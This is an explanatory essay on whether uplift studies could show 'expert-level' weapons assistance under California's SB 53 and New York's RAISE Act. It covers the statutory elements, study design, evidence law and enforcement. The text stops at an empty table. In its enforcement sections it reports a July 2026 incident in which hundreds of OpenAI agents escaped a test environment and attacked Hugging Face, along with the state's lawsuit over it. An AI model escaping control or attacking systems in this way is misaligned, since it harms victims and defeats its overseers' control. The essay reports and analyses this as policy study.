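# Uplift studies as proof of expert-level weapons assistance under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

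## What the two laws say and what an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI model with people who have no access or who use another tool, such as a search engine. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's performance. AI companies and outside researchers use these studies to find out, among other things, whether a chatbot could help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. In those studies, participants answer test questions, write plans or do harmless laboratory tasks as substitutes for actual weapons work.

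California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. Most of those duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", part of which concerns a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Neither law provides a method for determining when assistance has reached that level. Uplift studies are the main experimental evidence available, and the question is whether a result from one could show that a model's assistance is expert-level.

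Both laws mainly require disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align the act with California's law, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model.

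### The six elements of catastrophic risk

In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted bill, the definition is one long sentence with a list of exclusions after it. For weapons it comes apart into six elements, and a risk has to satisfy all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.
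3. The model provides assistance that is "expert-level".
4. The assistance is in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
5. The developer's activity will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.
6. The risk does not fall under the public-information exclusion.

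Two alternatives can take the place of elements 3 and 4, though neither has much to do with helping a person build a weapon. One is a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, and the other is a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law sometimes miss that its elements are cumulative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists mass casualties and expert-level weapons assistance as if either were enough. In the statute, the assistance defines the type of incident and the casualties define its scale. The definition therefore excludes expert-level help with a weapon that could injure only three people and do little damage, as well as a weapons disaster with hundreds of victims in which the model gave only trivial help.

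The law sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable" or "material", so a developer cannot look up whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack counts. The law also has no rule for weighing probability against severity. A small chance of a very large attack could plausibly be material, but a developer could argue that it isn't.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. A model that never leaves the company can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, and a study of an unreleased model can bear on the definition as directly as a study of a public chatbot. The model must pass the computing threshold, with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added to the original training run. SB 53's whistleblower chapter drops that threshold and extends the definition to any "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output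 and many possible uses) from a frontier developer. New York's coverage may also grow. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would reach any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

Because the statute says "creation or release", help with either one is enough. The help does not have to cover the whole job, because the phrase is "assistance in", and someone who solves one hard step for a weapon-maker has assisted in making the weapon. Whether one step is enough to matter depends on what counts as a material contribution, and the statute again sets no numerical threshold.

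The public-information exclusion limits what any study can prove. A risk doesn't count if it comes from model output that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer can therefore defend itself by pointing to a textbook with substantially similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

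It is less clear how much the textbook defense covers. A paragraph in an obscure thesis may be hard to find, but it is "accessible" to anyone who knows it exists. But suppose a model takes facts scattered over forty papers, puts them in order, drops the wrong ones and explains the rest to someone with no training. Each fact is public, but the ordered explanation may not be public in any similar form. The exclusion also covers "information", and much of what an adviser does, such as working out why a particular person's attempt failed, has no published counterpart.

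*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended that September, gives some evidence of what legislators intended. It lists the exclusion among changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. It also cites a recommendation, from the expert group Newsom convened after his 2024 veto, that policymakers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by older technologies such as search engines. In the committee's example, a search engine might point someone toward information about dangerous pathogens, whereas a frontier model "can synthesize that information and guide a user". On that view, the exclusion can cover the raw facts without covering a model's synthesis and guidance. But this is a committee's view rather than statutory text, and a developer could fairly reply that "substantially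 similar" was meant to allow some reorganizing of public information. The choice of comparison group in an uplift study, often people with internet search, therefore matters legally as well as scientifically.

New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the California definition and its exclusion almost word for word, apart from numbering and how it writes figures. The State Senate passed an earlier version, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on June 12, 2025, as its sponsor announced in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). That version instead used the term "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled through the "creation or use" of such a weapon. It prohibited deploying any model that would create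 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had neither the phrase "expert-level" nor a public-information exclusion.

The amendments removed the prohibition, and California's law has no equivalent. Neither law makes it an offense to provide expert-level assistance or to build a model that could provide it. The weapons clause defines a risk, and the duties concern how a developer assesses, manages and describes that risk. A company can violate them by, for example, making misleading statements or ignoring its own framework. So a study can be relevant before anyone has attempted an attack, and it would not have to show that the model has ever helped a real attacker.

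### What "expert-level" could mean

"Expert-level" is the hardest phrase in the definition of "catastrophic risk", and neither law explains it. California's law has no built-in process for defining it. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "catastrophic risk" is not on its list. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which implements the act according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), can make rules and could use them to define the phrase.

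Expert-level assistance can be read in at least three ways. Suppose a chatbot helps a novice repair a watch. On a quality reading, the assistance is expert-level if the advice is as good as a watchmaker would give. On a performance reading, it is expert-level if the novice repairs the watch as well as a watchmaker would. On a specialist-knowledge reading, it is expert-level if the advice concerns matters that only watchmakers know. These readings can easily give different results. If the advice is excellent but the novice's hands shake too much to do the repair well, the assistance is expert-level on every reading except the performance one. If the chatbot passes on one trade secret in a muddled and mostly useless answer, the assistance is expert-level only on the specialist-knowledge reading.

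The quality reading fits the grammar best, because "expert-level" describes "assistance", which the model provides. The clause doesn't mention who receives the assistance or how well that person does afterwards. California's act also contains an instruction to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which favors a reading that doesn't excuse a developer because the user was clumsy. New York's article has no matching instruction. The weakness of this reading is that the phrase doesn't define the level of expertise. A lecturer in microbiology and a veteran of a state weapons program are both experts, but their help would differ enormously in value, so someone has to decide which of them sets the level, and on which task.

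The performance reading tracks the danger, since people worry that chatbots might let a person without training do what only trained people could do before. The California committee's analysis similarly describes the capabilities in the definition as ones that would once "have required expert-level knowledge". But that wording is loose. It applies to all three kinds of incident, and it is hard to see what expertise a model's escape from its own developer would formerly have required. The reading also gives odd results when the user is already an expert. A trained virologist performs like an expert with or without the model, so either all help to her counts or none of it does. The statute also accounts for the user's performance elsewhere, because a developer's activity is unlikely to contribute materially to mass casualties if the person helped cannot do anything dangerous with the help,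 however good the advice.

Under a strict version of the specialist-knowledge reading, "expert-level" means something close to secret, which makes the public-information exclusion nearly redundant. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make another part of the same statute redundant. A looser version avoids this problem by including published knowledge that few people outside the field have. But it would let a single obscure fact count as expert-level assistance, and "level" is an odd word for describing who knows a fact.

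Federal law offers only an analogy. The statute on material support for terrorism, section 2339A in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to provide support while knowing or intending that it will be used for certain violent offenses, including offenses with biological and chemical weapons. Support includes "expert advice or assistance", defined as "advice or assistance derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". This definition depends on the source of the advice and doesn't require that the advice be good or that the recipient improve. The section lists "training" separately and defines it by its intended effect on the recipient, as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge".

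The comparison counts somewhat against the performance reading of the state laws, because Congress used a different word to refer to the recipient's skill. It lends some support to the soft version of the specialist-knowledge reading. But applying the entire federal test to the state laws would make "expert-level" exclude almost nothing, since nearly every answer a chatbot gives about chemistry derives from scientific knowledge. The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows how low the federal bar is. An advocacy group wanted to teach members of a designated terrorist organization to use international law and to petition the United Nations, and the Court held that the statutory terms were not unconstitutionally vague as applied to those plans. Chesney explains in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* that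 advice on petitioning plainly fell under "training" and "expert advice or assistance".

The analogy to section 2339A offers only limited guidance. Section 2339A is a criminal provision that requires knowledge or intent, and Congress wrote it with human helpers in mind. The state laws are civil, and their definitions of risk have no such requirement. California's legislators also wrote "expert-level", which suggests a comparison with what an expert would provide, whereas the federal phrase requires only that the assistance derive from specialized knowledge. On balance, the quality reading is the most natural one for the state laws. Under that reading, the user's performance is relevant to material contribution, and the public availability of the information is relevant to the exclusion. A developer or an attorney general could still plausibly argue for one of the other readings, and a study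 that provides evidence under one reading may be nearly useless under another.

### An uplift study, worked through with invented numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps novices (people with little or no training in the relevant science) with laboratory work. They recruit 200 adults who have never worked in a laboratory and give them a week to finish a harmless procedure. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to use the chatbot and the internet, and the other 100 to use the internet alone. After a week, 30 people in the chatbot group and 20 in the internet-only group have finished.

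Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the gap to the chatbot. If volunteers had picked their own group, the confident and technically minded would probably have chosen the chatbot, and they would have done better even without it. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so with a hundred people in each, one can still end up with a few more people who are good with their hands. The interval discussed below is partly meant to allow for that.

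The people with only the internet are the comparison group, and an uplift figure can't be interpreted without knowing who was in that group. Suppose another hundred people had only a printed task sheet, and 5 of them finished. Compared with this group, the chatbot group's 30 successes would be a sixfold improvement, but the internet would account for 15 of the 25 extra successes and the chatbot for 10.

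The study's endpoint, the outcome it counts, is finishing the procedure. Researchers could have chosen a different endpoint, such as a written test score or an expert's rating of a plan, and the result might have been different. A chatbot can raise test scores without raising the number of people who finish, because someone can know the next step and still fail to carry it out. Counting only complete success can also miss partial progress, such as when a chatbot helps many people get from the second step of a five-step procedure to the fourth.

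Participants can't be kept from knowing whether they have a chatbot, so usually only the judges are blinded. They decide whether a product is good enough, or how many points a plan deserves, without knowing which group it came from. Blinding matters more when an expert grades an essay than when a machine reads the result, because an expert who expects the chatbot to help may grade generously without noticing. Essays are difficult to blind fully because chatbot prose is often easy to recognize.

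The effect size is how far the groups differ, commonly stated as a difference or a ratio. Here the chatbot group's success rate is 10 percentage points higher (30 percent against 20), or 1.5 times as high. A ratio alone doesn't show how many more people could succeed, because that also depends on the underlying rates. A rise from 1 percent to 3 percent triples the success rate but adds 20 successes for every thousand people who try, while a rise from 60 percent to 80 percent increases the rate by only a third but adds 200.

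The interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For the invented study, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points below zero to 22 points above it, or roughly 0.9 to 2.5 as a ratio. (If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true difference. Some studies instead report a Bayesian credible interval, which contains the true effect with 95 percent probability, given the data and the analysts' starting assumptions.) The results are therefore compatible with a chatbot that slightly lowers the success rate and with one that more than doubles it. Because the interval includes zero, a headline of "no significant uplift" would be correct by the conventional test, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the chatbot does not help. With 800 participants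 and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 16 points. Halving the width takes four times as many people, which is difficult when each of them needs a week of supervised bench time.

Advance registration means that researchers file their endpoint, sample size and method of analysis before they see any results. If a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless chatbot and tests each at the usual 5 percent level, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant. If the team can then choose which outcome to treat as the important one, it can report an effect that does not exist. A company that would prefer to find no effect could instead emphasize the endpoint with the smallest gap. A registered plan lets outsiders check for both.

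An uplift figure also depends on the study's set-up, not only on the model. Participants may have used a version with safeguards that block certain requests, or one without them. They may have had an hour of coaching in how to question a chatbot, or none, and they may have had a week to work or a year.

An uplift figure, however precise, is a difference between two groups, so it does not show whether either group performed at an expert level. Suppose the researchers add 50 professional technicians who work without the chatbot, and 45 of them finish. The novices with the chatbot, at 30 percent, are then 60 points short of professional performance, so the assistance was not expert-level on the performance reading. The quality reading remains open, because the advice may have been as good as a technician's even if the novices could not carry it out. To find out, the researchers would need another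 group of novices who got help from a human technician by telephone instead of from the chatbot. If about 30 percent of that group also finished, the chatbot's help would look roughly as useful as an expert's, even though most of the people who received it failed.

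## How a study would be used by a regulator or court

An official or judge would use a result like the invented one, with 30 successes against 20, as evidence on a narrower question than whether a chatbot gives expert-level help. The question might be whether a company misled the public about its tests, whether it kept the promises in its own framework, whether an employee had good grounds for contacting the attorney general, or whether a model contributed to an attack that has already happened. These questions require different proof, and the words "expert-level assistance" hardly matter for some of them.

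Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) have to pay them. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws penalize the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement of the kind the law forbids, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses don't mention them, so a smaller company that lied would owe nothing under those clauses. The sums are modest for a large developer, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy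 and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments had cut the state's maximum from $10 million.

New York's act expressly creates no private right of action, so a victim or customer can't sue under it. AGORA's copy of California's act has no such sentence. The act lets only the attorney general seek the civil penalty and lets certain employees sue over retaliation, but it doesn't address whether anyone else could use a violation to support a claim under another law. A customer might try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice seek restitution or an injunction. The company would answer that legislators meant the attorney general to be the only enforcer.

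### Misleading statements about risk

Both laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. They exempt a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover a sincere but careless claim, or one that a reasonable person could have made but the developer knew was wrong.

Suppose the company behind the invented study announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk from weapons assistance. To prove that claim false, the attorney general would have to establish all six elements of the definition of catastrophic risk. It would be much easier to show that the company misdescribed its evidence. If its report said that people with the chatbot "did no better" than people with the internet alone, the attorney general could disprove that by comparing the report with the study's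 internal figures, whether or not the chatbot's help was expert-level.

The statement "We found no statistically significant uplift" would be harder to attack because it is true by the conventional test. A court would want to know what the company left out, such as whether staff had warned that 200 people were too few to detect a moderate effect, or whether the team had changed its endpoint after seeing the results. A trial that finished in June can't make a statement from March unreasonable, but it could make it unreasonable for the company to repeat that statement for its next model.

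A company could also leave out an unfavorable trial. The required summary of risk assessments must include their results, so a report that omits the trial may not comply. The good-faith exemption applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so the company couldn't rely on it here. It could still argue that a summary can leave things out, and neither law specifies how much.

### Breaches of a company's own framework

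A claim that a company broke its framework doesn't require interpreting the statutory standard. If the framework promises certain safeguards once novices reach a given score, and novices in a trial reach it, releasing the model without those safeguards is a violation even if the model's help fell well short of expert-level. If the framework promises a trial before each release, skipping the trial is a violation, so a violation can occur without any study. Conversely, a developer could comply with its framework even if its model gives expert-level help with a weapon, as long as the model stays below every threshold the developer has set.

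This route's value depends on how specific the developer's promises are. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" matters like thresholds and safeguards. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which should make vague commitments harder to defend. A developer can also change its framework, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

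In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the commitments in its own safety framework. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that he thought SB 53 required little of companies beyond adopting a voluntary plan, changing it as needed, and not violating it or lying about it. The dispute did not involve weapons, but an uplift study could easily lead to a similar one between a company and its critics over whether a result met the framework's wording.

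### What a crossed threshold concedes

Both laws let large developers define their own capability thresholds, but specify that the thresholds are for assessing whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A company that announces that its model has crossed a threshold is therefore acknowledging, in nearly the statute's own terms, that the model has such capabilities. Courts in both states generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the hearsay rule, which usually bars statements made outside court, would be unlikely to exclude the announcement.

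How much a developer admits in the announcement depends on how its threshold compares with the statutory wording. OpenAI set out its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

| Standard | Whom the model helps | Weapons | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
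| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anyone | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI "High" | People with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological and chemical threats | Framework aims at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known chemical and biological weapons | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
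| Anthropic CB-2 | Capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

"High" is harder to meet than the statutory clause in most respects. The model has to enable people to create the threat, whereas the statute requires only assistance in creating or releasing a weapon. The threshold also concerns novices, so a model that was useful only to trained scientists could fall under the statute without being High. But High may be easier to meet in the level of expertise it requires. Some novices might need only a patient tutor with a graduate student's knowledge, and a developer could argue that this isn't expert-level assistance. The baselines are similar. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, and the statute's public-information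 exclusion also doesn't count what other foundation models would have provided.

CB-1 resembles High and compares with the statute in much the same way. CB-2 is far above the statutory clause, because a model could give expert-level help with a known weapon that might kill 200 people and still fall far short of CB-2. A finding that a model has not crossed CB-2 is therefore weak evidence that it falls outside the statute. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. An attorney general would find it more useful that Anthropic also wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

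The companies can reasonably reply that they often act before they are sure. When OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area, in July 2025, it called the step a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a predecessor of CB-1. Such statements show that a company foresaw the risk, which is strong evidence for the "foreseeable" element, but they are weaker evidence that the help was expert-level. If courts treated them as full admissions, companies would have a reason to raise their thresholds or delay precautions.

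Companies usually test for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed, but the statutory definition concerns the risk from what the developer actually does with the model. A developer can concede that the model would be dangerous without safeguards but argue that its filters and account checks make the remaining risk immaterial. This argument is weaker for theft than for use through the company's own service, because a thief could run a copied model without those filters, and the definition includes "storage" among the developer's activities.

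### An employee's disclosure

California's whistleblower chapter, Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2, requires the least from a study. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The employee can turn out to be wrong, so a small or unfinished trial with a wide interval might be enough. A scientist who sees that an internal result contradicts a published report has an even easier case, because the second ground doesn't require any danger.

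The whistleblower protection covers only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That should include someone who runs weapons-related uplift studies but may not include an engineer who only hears about the results from colleagues. Late amendments removed contractors, which matters because companies often hire outside firms to run the trials. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the narrowed eligibility. The chapter also protects disclosures only if they are made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports. California's general whistleblower law still applies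 and may fill some of these gaps.

An employee who alleges retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the disclosure contributed to the company's decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden, that it would have made the same decision anyway. The law-firm site Regulatory Oversight (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. The chapter spells out those remedies but also preserves remedies under other laws, so an employee could seek damages under those laws.

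New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers some independent contractors, so a contractor who ran the same trial could have a stronger claim in New York than in California.

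### After an attack

The developer's own staff would probably be the first to apply the statutory wording to a real event. Both laws require a developer to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so the company would have to decide within days whether its model had given expert-level assistance. It could not recruit volunteers and run a trial in 72 hours, so it would read the attacker's conversations with the model instead.

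Those logs are relevant to almost every part of the definition. They record what the model told the attacker, whereas an uplift study measures an average across people in a trial. Specialists could compare the model's answers with the advice they would have given, which would directly test the quality reading. They could also search for each answer in published sources to see whether the public-information exclusion applies. Investigators could compare the dates of the conversations with the dates of purchases and experiments to see whether the attacker followed the advice.

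The company's logs would not settle everything. The attacker may have used several chatbots, or run a downloadable model on a private computer that left no company logs. Logs also can't show what the attacker would have managed without the model, but an earlier study could help estimate that. If similar people in a trial did almost as well with the internet alone as with the model, the company could argue that its model contributed little. If they did far worse without the model, the state would have the stronger argument (in toxic-exposure cases, some courts ask whether the exposure at least doubled the risk). A study from before the attack could also show that the company knew what its model could do.

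Neither law requires developers to keep conversation logs. The retention rule covers only material that developers redact from published compliance documents, which they must keep for five years. A developer may also keep logs that no one reads. In a complaint against OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents in July 2026, the state alleged that the company missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack from the victim.

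The reporting duty also has gaps. A plot the police foil causes no harm, so it wouldn't be reportable under this category even if the logs were full of expert-level advice. It is also unclear whether an attack that injured three people but could have killed hundreds would count. The risk was catastrophic, but a company could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties hasn't materialized until that many people are hurt. Under New York's act, a large developer may always argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

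### The case against OpenAI

California has since taken an AI company to court without relying on SB 53's definition. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident, in which hundreds of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

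*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Much of the reason is that the statute requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed.

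The allegations nevertheless resemble conduct that SB 53 penalizes. The state claims that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. In a similar case about weapons, if a company publicly described its model as safe while its own uplift study indicated otherwise, the attorney general could allege deception without proving that the assistance was expert-level or that 50 people were at risk.

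Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could also be larger than those under SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties because it counted individual deceptive communications as separate violations. A court can also issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models may matter more than the money.

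The weapons clause itself appears to be untested in court.

### The burden of proof and the rules on expert evidence

Civil cases in both states ordinarily require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, and neither act sets a higher standard for its penalties. If the existence of a risk is in dispute, the attorney general would have to show that a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe more likely than not existed, though the catastrophe itself could be very unlikely.

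The civil burden of proof also differs from statistical significance. The invented study found no significant uplift by the conventional test, yet an analyst who started with no view either way would put the probability that the chatbot helped at about 95 percent. A court could find that the chatbot probably helped, but it would still have to decide whether the help was expert-level and whether it mattered.

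Before a judge weighs a study, an expert usually has to explain it, and each state limits what experts can present. In California the leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A dental-implant company with 1998 profits of about $101,000 sued the university over a clinical trial. Its expert compared the company with the industry's largest firms and estimated its lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion. The state's supreme court upheld the exclusion of his testimony, holding that judges must exclude expert opinion that is speculative, relies on the kind of material experts can't reasonably use, or isn't supported by the material it relies on. Judges may not, however, choose between reasonable but competing scientific views.

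Under *Sargon*, an expert could testify with little difficulty that novices with a chatbot finished a harmless procedure more often than those without one. A court might well exclude the expert's opinion if it predicted mass casualties from that result alone, because such a prediction would need much more evidence about the remaining steps.

California also applies *People v. Kelly* (1976), which requires evidence from a new scientific technique to meet three conditions. The relevant scientists must generally accept the method, a qualified witness must present the evidence, and the people who used the method must have followed the correct procedures. New York applies a similar test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Random assignment and blinded grading would easily pass either test. Treating performance on a harmless substitute as a measure of ability with a real weapon is newer and more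 debatable. A company could argue that scientists have not generally accepted that step, and the state could answer that it is an ordinary inference for the court to weigh.

In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), New York's highest court also required evidence of sufficient exposure. A gas station worker with leukemia blamed benzene in gasoline. The court agreed that benzene can cause the disease, but it rejected his experts' opinions for lack of foundation because they hadn't shown that he was exposed to enough of it. It did not require an exact dose, and it accepted that an expert might instead compare a worker's exposure with that of people in published studies. In an uplift case, evidence that chatbots can help people with laboratory work would correspond to evidence that benzene can cause leukemia. The state would still need evidence that the particular model gave enough help, on a task that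 mattered, to people like those the state was worried about.

An unpublished study can meet these tests, since neither state requires publication. Hearsay is the larger obstacle. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), a California expert can describe general background from the literature but can't present case-specific facts as true just because a document contains them. The results of an uplift study on the model in dispute seem case-specific, so the researchers who ran it might have to testify.

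A judge can't check whether a study supports an expert's conclusion if the participants, tasks or scoring rules are redacted. The attorney general can demand the full version, and a court can keep it confidential, but the company may resist. In its complaint, the California Attorney General accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications. The five-year retention rule covers only what a company removed from a published document. If the company published two paragraphs about a trial and redacted nothing, the rule doesn't require it to keep the raw data.

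A study that a company ran itself is more useful to the state than to the company, because the company can't easily attack its own methods, and a court has reason to be suspicious when the company offers the study in its defense. In *Kelly*, the court doubted that a leading promoter of voice identification could fairly report what other scientists thought of it. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting results from DNA software developed and used only by the city's medical examiner. The court said this arrangement invited bias. A company could reduce the problem by registering its plan in advance and giving outside scientists the data.

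These rules apply in court, but a regulator reading a summary or drafting a rule can consider a study that a judge might exclude. In New York, the office that receives confidential summaries of companies' internal-use assessments has to consider passing them to the attorney general. California's act lets officials forward incident reports and employee disclosures to other agencies, but its forwarding clause doesn't mention such summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services could therefore hold a worrying study of an unreleased model without the attorney general seeing it.

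### Who could clarify the words

No California agency has clear authority to define "expert-level assistance". The Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, and its yearly review does not cover "catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power. The attorney general's office is building an AI oversight program with its own experts, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The office could publish its interpretation of "expert-level assistance", but courts would not have to follow it.

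New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", whereas lawyers at DWT note that California has no broad rulemaking authority. The act also invites the office to consider extra reporting and publication requirements. A rule requiring developers to disclose the participants, comparison group, endpoint and interval of every uplift study would be well within the office's power, but a rule defining "expert-level" would be easier to challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) New York's highest court struck down statewide smoking restrictions because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office could defend a definition that added detail to the legislature's phrase, but probably not one that dropped an element or lowered the casualty figure. From 2028 the office can also use its annual report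 to recommend changes to the act, including to any of its definitions.

Illinois has enacted a law that also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A New York rule or a California judgment could guide Illinois courts where the definitions match. The federal government could instead make the question moot. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards both acts as prime targets. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

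## Knowledge tests taken with and without a model

The cheapest uplift study is a knowledge test. Researchers give people a set of questions or computer tasks and compare the scores of those who have a model with those who don't. The test doesn't require a laboratory, and researchers can give the same questions to experts and to the model itself. The comparison with experts makes these tests attractive to anyone trying to apply the words "expert-level", because it seems to answer the statutory question directly.

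Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually long study of this kind, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots, and "in silico" means done on a computer.) Most of the team came from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that created several of the tests.

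### Who took the tests, and how

The 57 participants were self-described novices, with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from outside the sciences with degrees in subjects like English, film and sociology, took the written tests over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program in Python, and did the coding tasks, usually one each.

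The researchers also assigned the two cohorts differently. Each of the ten alternated between using models on one task and only the internet on the next, so everyone served as their own comparison. This removes differences in ability between the groups, though a fixed rotation is not random assignment. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 programmers to one task and one condition.

When participants had access to models, they could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11 percent of participants used it. Without models, participants could search the web but had to avoid AI-written summaries in the search results. The researchers logged model use on their own platform and couldn't rule out that someone consulted a chatbot elsewhere. They thought this unlikely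 because most written-test participants worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for a high score.

| Task set | What it asks for | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
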